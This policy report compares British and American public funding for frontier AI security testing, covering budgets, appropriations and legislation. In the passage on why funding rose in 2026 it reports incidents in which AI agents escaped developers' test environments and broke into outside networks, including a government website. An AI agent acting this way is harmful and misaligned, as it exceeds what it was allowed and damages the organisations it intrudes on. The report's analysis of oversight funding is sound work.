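| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
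| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Defending networks with AI agents, including a £25m fund for British firms |
| Total | 415 | |

Testing gets 29% of this total and protection gets the rest. The biosecurity lab alone will receive almost as much public money as the institute's increase. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes it as an independent non-profit, which the government expects both philanthropists and taxpayers to support. Donations could protect the lab if the Treasury later cuts its grant, but they would also give donors some influence over its research. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, is a directorate of its department and depends directly on the department's budget.

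Reported totals for the wider package range from about £600 million to more than £700 million. The earlier figure of £621 million covers only the items announced on 24 October, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) notes that the government never presented it as a total. techUK's higher figure includes items that became public with the Budget four days later. The difference, none of which went to testing, comes mostly from £60 million for an AI Pathfinder Fund, for work across government, and £20 million for buying research from British companies.

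The Budget also funded another frontier AI security item, a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, which received £40 million according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If this is separate from the four programmes, the security total is £455 million. *Budget comments* also mentions £154 million for cyber defences, but that probably includes some or all of the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, so adding it could count the same money twice.

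### The Budget of 28 October

Healey found this money in a bad year for the public finances. The war in the Middle East had raised borrowing costs, and the OBR expected the government to pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest than it had forecast in the spring. According to HM Treasury, this more than accounted for the fall in headroom to £15 billion. The spring headroom of about £24 billion had depended partly on luck. ICAEW's *chancellor holds the line in first ever non fiscal fiscal event* (2026) attributes £6 billion of extra expected tax receipts in the spring forecast to a rise in share prices.

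Healey could have rebuilt the headroom with a broad tax rise, but he chose to let it shrink. The government still expected to meet both its fiscal rules, and it forecast that headroom would recover to £22 billion in 2030-31.

The largest new support for households was a £100 energy payment, which HM Treasury expected to reach up to 20 million homes in England. This would cost up to £2 billion, excluding similar support for the rest of the UK. A temporary increase in a tax on banks' profits funds both the payment and an extended VAT cut on electricity. If the government had given the institute's £120 million to the same households, each would have received another £6. Voters are far more likely to notice the £100 payment than the institute's testing, and Healy and Malhotra's research on disaster relief suggests that they are also more likely to reward the payment.

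| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| Extra for the AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Four AI security programmes | 415 |
| Household energy payments in England | up to 2,000 |
| Gap in the defence investment plan | 4,700 |
| Extra debt interest, per year | 14,000 |
| Headroom in 2029-30 | 15,000 |

The items cover different periods, so the table gives only a sense of scale. The extra debt interest, at £14 billion a year, comes to £120 million about every three days. Even dropping all four security programmes would barely have changed the headroom.

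Defence spending competed more directly for money, because the government funded it partly from other departments' budgets. In June 2026 the outgoing prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced £15 billion more for defence but identified funding for only £10.3 billion of it. According to LBC's *Burnham left to find extra cash*, about £4 billion of that funding came from cutting other departments' capital budgets by 1% over four years. The transport and energy departments had to find another £2.8 billion between them, mainly by cancelling or delaying projects. The Treasury covered £2.4 billion by taking over costs such as possible security guarantees for Ukraine, and the Ministry of Defence raised about £1 billion by selling land and reordering its own plans.

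Starmer left his successor, Andy Burnham, to find the remaining £4.7 billion. That became the job of Burnham's chancellor, Healey, who had resigned as defence secretary that June because he thought defence spending was too low. LBC reports that he took about £3 billion from a second 1% cut to departments' capital budgets and £1.7 billion from a reserve the Treasury had not yet allocated. The health department contributed through a £1 billion cut to its capital budget over four years, according to HSJ's *Treasury takes £1bn from health capital for defence* (2026).

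Every department, including the science department (DSIT), gave up at least 1% of its capital budget in the June round, according to Civil Service World's *Defence Investment Plan largely funded by reallocating departments’ capital budgets* (2026). DSIT's research plans average about £14.6 billion a year. If all of that counts as capital and none was exempt, a 1% cut in each round would take roughly £585 million over the four years of the June round and £440 million over the three years of the October round. The total, about £1 billion, would be more than eight times what the institute gained. The actual loss could be smaller, because ministers may have protected some research.

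Conventional defence therefore took money from the department that houses the institute, but the institute's total funding rose. Any guns-versus-butter trade-off was between other capital projects on one side and defence and AI security on the other.

### Why the money rose in 2026

The same department had cut the institute's funding by 9% a year earlier, so any explanation of the increase has to account for its timing. Two of the likely explanations are less convincing because they already applied in 2025.

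On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new team, run with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but the government narrowed its remit at the same time. The new name did not by itself bring in more money. Four months later, the Spending Review gave the institute less per year than it was already getting.

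The institute was already involved in security work under its old name. In November 2024 the government launched a Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.22 million, and the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead* lists the AI Safety Institute among the laboratory's partners, alongside the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The new name may have helped more in 2026. Professional Security's account of the Budget links the money Healey announced for the institute to his remark that national security is a government's first duty. A body with "security" in its name fits that argument, but nobody can know whether Healey would have given less to an AI Safety Institute.

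The growth argument also doesn't explain why ministers wanted more testing in one year than in another. In both 2025 and 2026, the government claimed that people and firms would adopt AI faster if they trusted it, which is a respectable reason for any level of testing. But in 2025, the money for growth went mainly to computing power and investment in companies.

The evidence of danger did change in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from public release after the model found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, responded by announcing early work on a national defence system that could find and repair flaws at machine speed. The government also promised £90 million to improve smaller businesses' defences, according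 to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*.

More direct evidence followed when AI agents escaped from companies' test environments and broke into other organisations' networks. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the incident became public in September. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents of their own. The institute exists to detect this kind of failure before a model's release, so the incidents strengthened the case for testing as well as for cyber defence.

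The incidents don't explain the whole package, since the biosecurity initiative received the most money and none of the incidents involved a pathogen. The companies' offer of up to £200 million in model credits may have made the lab more attractive to ministers, who could announce a £300 million project for £100 million of public money.

The change of prime minister came after the worst incidents and before the Budget, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents. A new chancellor can revise a predecessor's settlement without admitting a mistake, and Healey had just left a job devoted entirely to security. But Jarvis had announced the Cyber Shield under Starmer, so at least part of the package did not depend on Burnham taking office. The institute has now received money under three prime ministers from two parties, which suggests that support for it does not depend on one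 leader.

Lobbying probably mattered less. techUK had asked for more money for the institute and welcomed the increase as a success. It also asked for tax support for companies that develop open-source AI and for help with the cost of AI adoption for small firms, but got neither. The government seems to have granted the requests that matched its own priorities.

The incidents are therefore the most likely reason the institute got an increase in 2026 and not in 2025, and the new government's first Budget gave ministers an opportunity to provide it. The increase was small enough that fiscal pressure did not prevent it. This fits the pattern Jones and Baumgartner found in American budgets, where spending stays nearly level until an event forces an issue onto the agenda. But this is only one decision, and the government has not published the discussions behind it.

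### The PHP alarm

Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. In Britain, 32 government services went down for a time, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, and the National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaws, to contain the problem. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* said no successful attacks had been reported at that point.

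The timetable makes it unlikely that the alarm led to the new funding, although The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions the alarm in its report on the money. The Treasury sent its emerging Budget package to the OBR on 25 September, and the OBR returned a first estimate of its effects on 2 October. On 12 October, ten days before the alarm, the government announced that it would extend two pilot schemes that had already found and fixed more than a thousand possible vulnerabilities in its own systems. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the announcement also covered preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI.

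Parts of the package also needed far more than two days' work. The Cyber Shield had been in preparation since April. By the time the government announced the biosecurity lab, officials had agreed contributions from four companies and chosen the lab's legal form.

The evidence is weaker for the £120 million. The package of 25 September was provisional, and the OBR's account does not show whether it included the institute's money. The sum is so small relative to total public spending that the Treasury could have added or enlarged it later without noticeably changing the forecast. techUK had asked for more funding before the Budget, but this does not show that the chancellor had agreed to it.

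The alarm could still have affected how ministers presented the package, or made it harder for the Treasury to trim the package at the last minute. It may also have influenced the £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit, which was not among the items of 24 October. But that unit deals with AI agents that act without permission, as happened in the summer's incidents, whereas people using AI had found the PHP flaws. The preparations announced on 12 October more likely led to the unit's funding.

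### Objections and the government's replies

Most political criticism targeted the Budget as a whole. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, said it was not bold enough, and Robert Jenrick of Reform UK called it a "nothing burger". The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, described a collection of "fiddly measures" that would do little for growth, and the Resolution Foundation complained that Healey had spread the money too thinly. According to LBC, Healey denied that the Budget was insignificant, citing its energy reforms and defence spending.

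Businesses objected to specific parts of the AI package. James Mackay, who runs the security training company MetaCompliance, told Professional Security that most of the money goes to national defences, although many attacks begin with an employee's mistake and AI is making it easier to deceive people. He added that the government had not said when its new tools would be ready or how far they would act without human oversight. techUK noted that companies offering independent checks of AI systems could now bid for some research contracts, but that the government's wider plan for developing such checks had no budget of its own.

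Others wanted more help for domestic industry. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, warned before the Budget that Britain risked becoming a "vassal state" of foreign technology companies. The government responded with the extra money for its Sovereign AI Fund, but techUK called the sums modest by international standards.

A more basic objection came from people who want AI development to slow down. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the real political divide was between shaping AI in the public interest and being passive about it. He criticised people on the left who would leave the technology to foreign countries and people on the right who would leave it to "tech barons". This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone can want to shape AI by slowing it down. The institute can warn ministers about a dangerous model,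 but a larger testing budget doesn't give them the power to stop its release.

The institute's budget is also tiny compared with the spending of the companies it examines. CNA reports that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in the previous year. The whole £120 million is worth about 1.3% of that at the exchange rate CNA used. Testing models costs far less than training them, so the institute doesn't need to match these companies' spending, but it does have to compete with them for staff.

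More money would not solve the problem of access to models, either. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. According to TechRadar, Narayan said the government had since worked with the White House to keep its pre-release access. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the newest models, after talks with the developers and the US government. More staff and better equipment may make the institute a more valuable partner for Washington, but British funding can't secure access if an American president is prepared to block it.

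The 2027 spending review will reopen the institute's budget. Healey has told cabinet colleagues to expect hard decisions, and Jarvis, while briefly defence secretary in June, said defence would be the government's top priority in the review. UA.News' *UK government plans to cover £4.7 billion shortfall in defence plan* reports that the review must also set out how Britain will raise defence spending to 3% of GDP by 2030 and 3.5% by 2035. If the extra £120 million lasts only two years, the institute will need a further increase from the review just to keep the staff it has hired.

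## The American AI testing centre and its ten million dollars

The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department laboratory for measurement science and technical standards. The centre has had three names since 2023, and Congress has never passed a law to establish it. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 and the same maximum for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026).

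### Three names and no founding law

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after the president had signed an executive order on AI. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't give them money, and a later president can revoke it. In March 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on setting up the institute. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute's staff test their models before release, though no American law required them to.

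Supporters worried that the next president might close the institute. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write it into law. Congress did not, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025.

The institute survived because the commerce secretary can organise NIST's work without a specific law. In June 2025 the secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its focus to foreign AI systems and national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Because no law established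 the centre, a secretary can also close it by announcement.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* counts 93 posts across all of the agency's AI work in 2026, including the centre's staff, up from 81 the year before. Over the same period, the main research account that pays for them shrank from 2,675 posts to 2,450, while AI work grew.

### What Congress provided for 2026

The 2026 money came in a spending package that Congress passed in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill* gives the votes as 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. Three figures from this package appear in news reports, each a part of the one before:

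- $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole
- at least $55 million of that for AI
- up to $10 million of the AI money for the centre

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the act, in which Congress asked for "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement but "up to" $10 million for the centre. The $10 million was therefore a maximum, and NIST could have spent less on the centre without disobeying Congress, as long as it spent at least $55 million on AI.

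NIST's own documents give slightly higher figures, with $56 million for AI in 2026 and $11 million as the centre's existing budget. The extra million for the centre may come from NIST's other AI money.

Congress also gave NIST more work. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, the funding agreement directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models. But the centre's maximum funding was the same as in 2024, when there were fewer advanced models to test and most were less capable.

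The $1.85 billion overstates NIST's research budget, because $663 million of it was for earmarks, which are projects that individual members of Congress choose, often in their own states. Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement* lists some of them, including a biomedical training centre at Hood College and a design hub at the Maryland Institute College of Art. Earmarks do not pay for NIST's laboratories. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, separates earmarks from the rest of the budget. The table rearranges its figures.

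| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

NIST's total funding rose by 60% in 2026, but funding for its laboratories, which include the centre, fell by 1.6% before adjusting for inflation. The earmarks came to about 66 times the centre's maximum funding. Each earmark had a sponsor in Congress who could announce it to voters at home, an advantage AI testing lacks.

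### How large the requested cuts were

Congress had kept the laboratories' budget nearly level against the administration's wishes. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) reports that appropriators in both parties rejected most of the deep science cuts Trump had proposed in May 2025.

Published figures for the proposed cut to NIST differ widely because they cover different parts of it. The White House's budget outline gave $325 million for NIST as a whole. A summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee gives $150 million for "research and standards work". The difference of $175 million equals the entire budget of the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a programme that advises small manufacturers, which the administration wanted to stop funding. Federal Budget IQ's figures imply a still smaller cut of $100 million, but only to the main research account.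 The remaining $50 million was probably for buildings, which would make the three figures consistent:

100 (research account) + 50 (probably buildings) + 175 (manufacturing advice) = 325

The 2027 request is easy to misread in the same way. NIST describes it as a decrease of $993 million, more than half of its budget. But $663 million of that comes from not repeating the earmarks, which presidents don't normally request. Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget would fall from $1,184 million to $854 million, a cut of $330 million or 28%. The administration was asking for nearly the same cut that Congress had just refused.

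### The only increase in the request

The administration's 2027 request would cut NIST's overall budget but raise the centre's from $11 million to $27 million, which NIST lists as its only programme increase. Quantum research would get 32% less and biotechnology 35% less than they need to keep up with rising costs, and NIST's work on cybersecurity and privacy would lose 5%. Some of the research facing cuts may be useful against AI-enabled attacks.

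Gates and Szakal give the centre's new total as $28 million instead of $27 million. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17 million, including an adjustment of about $1 million for higher costs, and they probably added the full $17 million to the centre's $11 million.

About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of what American and foreign systems can do and what security threats they pose. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Under this report's definition, testing a model's political values is not frontier AI security, so the security increase may be somewhat smaller than $16 million.

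The increase would add 34 posts, including five for evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST expected some posts to stay empty for part of the first year, and budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. Their pay and benefits would come to about $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services and equipment.

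NIST also estimated what the money would achieve:

| Published reports on frontier models | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On these figures, the centre's budget would be about two and a half times as large, and its published output in 2027 would double. A testing body may also report some findings only to the developer or security agencies, so published reports capture only part of its work. Still, the table gives appropriators something specific to pay for, which is often difficult for prevention programmes to do.

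The administration justified the increase mainly on grounds of competition. The submission refers to spreading American AI abroad, staying ahead of foreign competitors and analysing leading Chinese models. It also mentions cyber, chemical and biological threats. NIST sent the request to Congress before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on the software company Hugging Face and before that summer's other incidents became public, so they can't explain the request. They may have strengthened the case afterwards, as they probably did in Britain, but the administration had no quick way to act on them through the American budget process.

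### The 2027 bills and the stopgap

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for commerce, justice and science on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The committee restored the full $175 million for the manufacturing partnership, but gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than even the president requested. The committee's Democrats put the cut to the laboratories at $119 million in their summary of the bill.

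The manufacturing partnership has centres in every state, and their clients are local businesses that can write to their representatives. The laboratories have no comparable network of supporters. This probably helps explain why the House committee rejected the proposed cut to the partnership but cut the laboratories slightly more than proposed, although both belong to the same agency. The laboratory cut also creates a problem for the AI centre, because if the House takes the centre's extra $16 million out of a laboratory budget of $725 million, NIST's other research must shrink even further than in the president's plan.

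The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) took six months longer, releasing its text on 12 November. According to the committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the text gives NIST $1.1 billion. Even if none of that went to earmarks, NIST would have less for its own programmes than the $1.18 billion it had in 2026.

Neither NIST's presentation on the House bill nor the Senate summary gives a separate figure for the centre. That figure would normally appear in the longer reports that accompany the bills, as the $10 million did in 2026. The account totals alone don't show whether either chamber accepted the $27 million request, because a committee could protect the centre while cutting NIST's budget, or do the reverse.

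The Senate bill also shows how other items can compete with the centre for money. It provides $81.1 billion, about $3 billion more than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* singles out the Census Bureau for an increase, because the constitution requires a census every ten years and the next is due in 2030. The bureau would get $1.9 billion, up from $1.5 billion in 2026. That increase is about 40 times the centre's budget, and the committee could not easily have avoided it.

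None of this was law at the end of November 2026. The Senate text is a draft for the committee's use. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when the committee would meet to debate its bills. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reports that a senior Democrat on the committee said Congress still had to agree on overall spending totals. Without those totals, the two chambers can't settle the amounts for individual agencies.

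Congress had passed no regular 2027 appropriation when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A continuing resolution signed on 2 September keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). At a rate of $10 million a year, the centre would receive about $2 million for the first 72 days of the fiscal year, compared with about $5.3 million under the request. More importantly, the centre can't confidently offer permanent jobs based on a budget that Congress may never approve.

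If Congress passes another stopgap in December, the centre's funding will probably stay at about its 2026 level for longer. The White House has sent Congress a list of the exceptions it wants in that stopgap. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* names only military ones: munitions, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile defence system.

### An authorisation without money

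In June 2026 the House Science, Space and Technology Committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill with support from both parties. It would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.

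That makes $120 million over six years, but the bill itself provides no money. Even if it became law, the appropriations committees would decide each year how much the centre received.

The $20 million is also less than the $27 million the administration requested for the first of those years. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed and that the right amount should be clearer before the full House considered the bill.

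The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more than $20 million, but he wanted to authorise the centre in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". He promised to work with the sponsors on the amount. His caution makes sense if the main aim was to get the centre into law, since a fivefold increase could have given other members a reason to oppose a bill that had no opponents in committee.

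Obernolte also offered, then withdrew, an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. This limit could matter more than the funding, because with $100 million and a low limit on experts, the centre could buy more computing power and outside research but might not have enough people to use them well.

| Sum for the centre | Amount | Status |
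|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | up to $10m | Law |
| 2027 stopgap | about the 2026 rate | Law until 11 December 2026 |
| 2027 request | $27m | Proposal to Congress |
| House Science Committee bill | $20m a year | Authorisation, not yet law |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100m a year | Withdrawn |

The centre can spend only the sums in the first two rows.

### The wider bill after the midterm elections

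Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that would put the centre into law as part of a broader agreement. According to Roll Call, the draft also included safety provisions for frontier models and limits on states' power to pass their own AI laws. Roll Call gives no sum for the centre in the draft, but Obernolte's amendment shows how much money he thought it might need.

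Combining these measures could win votes for the draft from members who care little about testing but want a single national rule for AI companies. It could also lose the votes of members who would support the centre alone but want to keep their state's AI law.

The November 2026 elections made the original bargain harder to keep. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her co-author, Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to these changes.

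A more demanding bill would probably pass the new House. In the Senate, Democrats would still need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Trump could veto the bill. If the bill that the science committee approved in June has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The change of control could affect the centre's funding sooner than its legal status. If the outgoing Congress passes another stopgap that lasts into 2027, Democrats will lead the negotiations over the final 2027 budget. Every Democrat on the House committee voted against the Republican bill in May, and SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* attributes this mainly to the bill's provisions on the Commerce and Justice departments. Democrats may try to reverse the cut to NIST's laboratories, which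 would allow the centre to grow without taking money from other research.

However, the plans Democrats have announced are mostly about oversight of AI companies and chip exports. Hearings and disclosure rules cost much less than a large testing programme, and they respond more directly to the voters who told pollsters that AI and data centres had influenced their choice. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with leaders from both parties and more than two dozen members, plans to help write legislation and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. The caucus has no budget to give, but its members could ask the appropriations committees to fund the centre, which would be an obvious source of technical advice after an incident.

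### Who asked for more money

The centre has organised supporters, but they are less powerful than the sponsors of earmarks. In April 2026, nine days before a House subcommittee voted on the 2027 bill, 26 organisations wrote to the leaders of the appropriations committee asking them to increase funding for NIST and the centre. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI 2026). The signatories included two universities, several think tanks, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the business software company Workday and a trade association for software firms. None of the largest AI developers signed it.

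The letter did not specify an amount. Its main arguments were American competitiveness and the trust that good measurement would create, and it said much less about catastrophic risks. These arguments matched the administration's reasons for wanting a larger centre, but the House committee still cut the laboratories' budget.

Advocates can also find it hard to tell whether they have won. ARI welcomed a "major increase" for NIST in a spending bill, apparently the 2026 one. The earmarks did raise NIST's total steeply, but its laboratory budget fell.

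By August 2026, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A company may have good reasons to want this, since government testers can use classified weapons knowledge that its own staff can't access. It may also hope that a respected federal tester will reassure customers and weaken the case for separate state rules. These motives don't make the request wrong, but they are a reason to ask whether a larger centre would be free to publish findings that embarrass the companies that lobbied for it.

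### Whether money is the main problem

A larger budget is easy to justify. The Associated Press puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, although most leading AI companies are American. NIST expects to publish twice as many reports in 2027 if it gets the increase. Testing methods also need work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Testers who check only whether the agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake along the way, so they have to examine every step, which takes more time.

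But several of the centre's problems in 2026 had little to do with its budget. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, an agency with more than 2,500 staff, has also served as the centre's acting director. A larger budget might make the job more attractive, but candidates may care at least as much about job security.

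The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It had published reports earlier on about the same budget, so a lack of money probably isn't the reason. The halt undermines NIST's case for the 2027 increase, which promises eight published reports instead of four. If officials don't allow publication, none will appear at either level of funding. Congress could pay for useful testing, but with the results unpublished, neither legislators nor the public could easily judge its quality.

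NIST had $51 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38 million of it, which also suggests that a lack of money was not its only constraint. The administration froze most federal hiring for much of that year, which may have made it harder for NIST to hire staff with the money. NIST carried money forward and planned to commit $70 million in 2026. Its accounts don't separate the centre from the rest of its AI work, so these figures may not reflect the centre's own spending.

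Pay is another obstacle. The senior technical posts in the 2027 request have salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000, and leading AI companies can offer several times as much. The requested money would create more of these posts but would not raise their salaries.

The government has also not decided what it wants the centre to do. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary agreement, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside firms that would evaluate their safety practices. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. A public tester could still provide an independent check, because the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. But the centre's own access also depends on agreements with the companies, which more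 money would not change.

The budget limits how much the centre can test, but it is probably not the first limit to remove. If the centre received $27 million but still had no permanent director or permission to publish, much of the benefit would be lost. A stable centre with the same $10 million could at least resume the reports it used to produce. It still could not test every important system thoroughly, and the shortage of money would then matter more.

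### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people see this as an opportunity, because a centre that the president's advisers rely on would be more prominent, and perhaps better funded, than an obscure part of a measurement laboratory. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and a connection to it might give the centre access to the much larger defence and intelligence budgets.

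The evidence for this financial benefit is weak so far. The administration had already requested $27 million in the spring, before the reported change, and Congress has not yet acted on the request. White House support can get a programme into the president's budget, but from January a Democratic Congress will decide whether to fund it. If the new arrangement leads Democrats to see the centre as part of Trump's political operation, the centre could lose the bipartisan support it had in June.

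Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts who serve the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objects that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

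Some secrecy is justified when findings are dangerous. Political oversight does not by itself prevent useful testing, since Britain's institute also answers to ministers. The greater concern is that the American centre's reporting line is informal. No founding law sets out whom its director answers to or what it must publish, so Congress has little to enforce if the White House asks for a finding to be delayed. The appropriations committees could attach rules on both to the 2027 money without waiting for the authorisation bill, and requiring the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation would cost almost nothing.

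## American defence, energy and cyber budgets

The White House's interest in the Commerce Department's testing centre has raised hopes that the centre might eventually draw on defence money. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for $46 billion for AI infrastructure, about 1,700 times the $27 million the administration requested for the centre. But by early December 2026 Congress had provided none of the $46 billion. Most of the money the administration wanted for AI in defence and energy would also not have paid for frontier AI security.

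### The $350 billion outside the regular budget

The White House's Office of Management and Budget described the $1.5 trillion defence request for 2027 as a 44% increase on 2026. About $1.45 trillion was for the Pentagon, and much of the rest was for nuclear weapons work in the Energy Department. The administration wanted $1.15 trillion through regular appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*).

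The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a political reason for the split. Republicans could pass a reconciliation bill on their own, but a regular defence bill would need some Democratic votes, and Democrats usually ask for more civilian spending in return. The administration proposed to cut non-defence spending by $73 billion, or 10%, and didn't want to trade that cut away. If the plan had worked, civilian programmes would have lost one of their main chances to get more money when defence spending rises.

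The Pentagon's own argument was more practical. Jules Hurst, its acting comptroller, told reporters that reconciliation gave the department more freedom over how and when to spend money on fast-changing technologies, according to MeriTalk. Officials also said that some of these projects needed a single large surge of spending. The AI money was part of a $102.5 billion category for new technology:

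| Next-generation technology and autonomy | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Drone production | 53.6 |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | 46.0 |
| AI-enabled deterrence (details classified) | 2.4 |
| Projects to speed up military use of AI | 0.5 |
| Total | 102.5 |

### What the AI money would buy

The $46 billion is for computing. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan to build hardened data centres at several sites and fill them with AI chips. VOI's *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem* reports two further sums for the agency that runs the military's networks: $12.3 billion for cooling, physical protection and rooms secure enough for classified work, and $4.2 billion for equipment such as modular data centres and encryption devices. The three sums total exactly $46 billion, so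 they are probably its parts.

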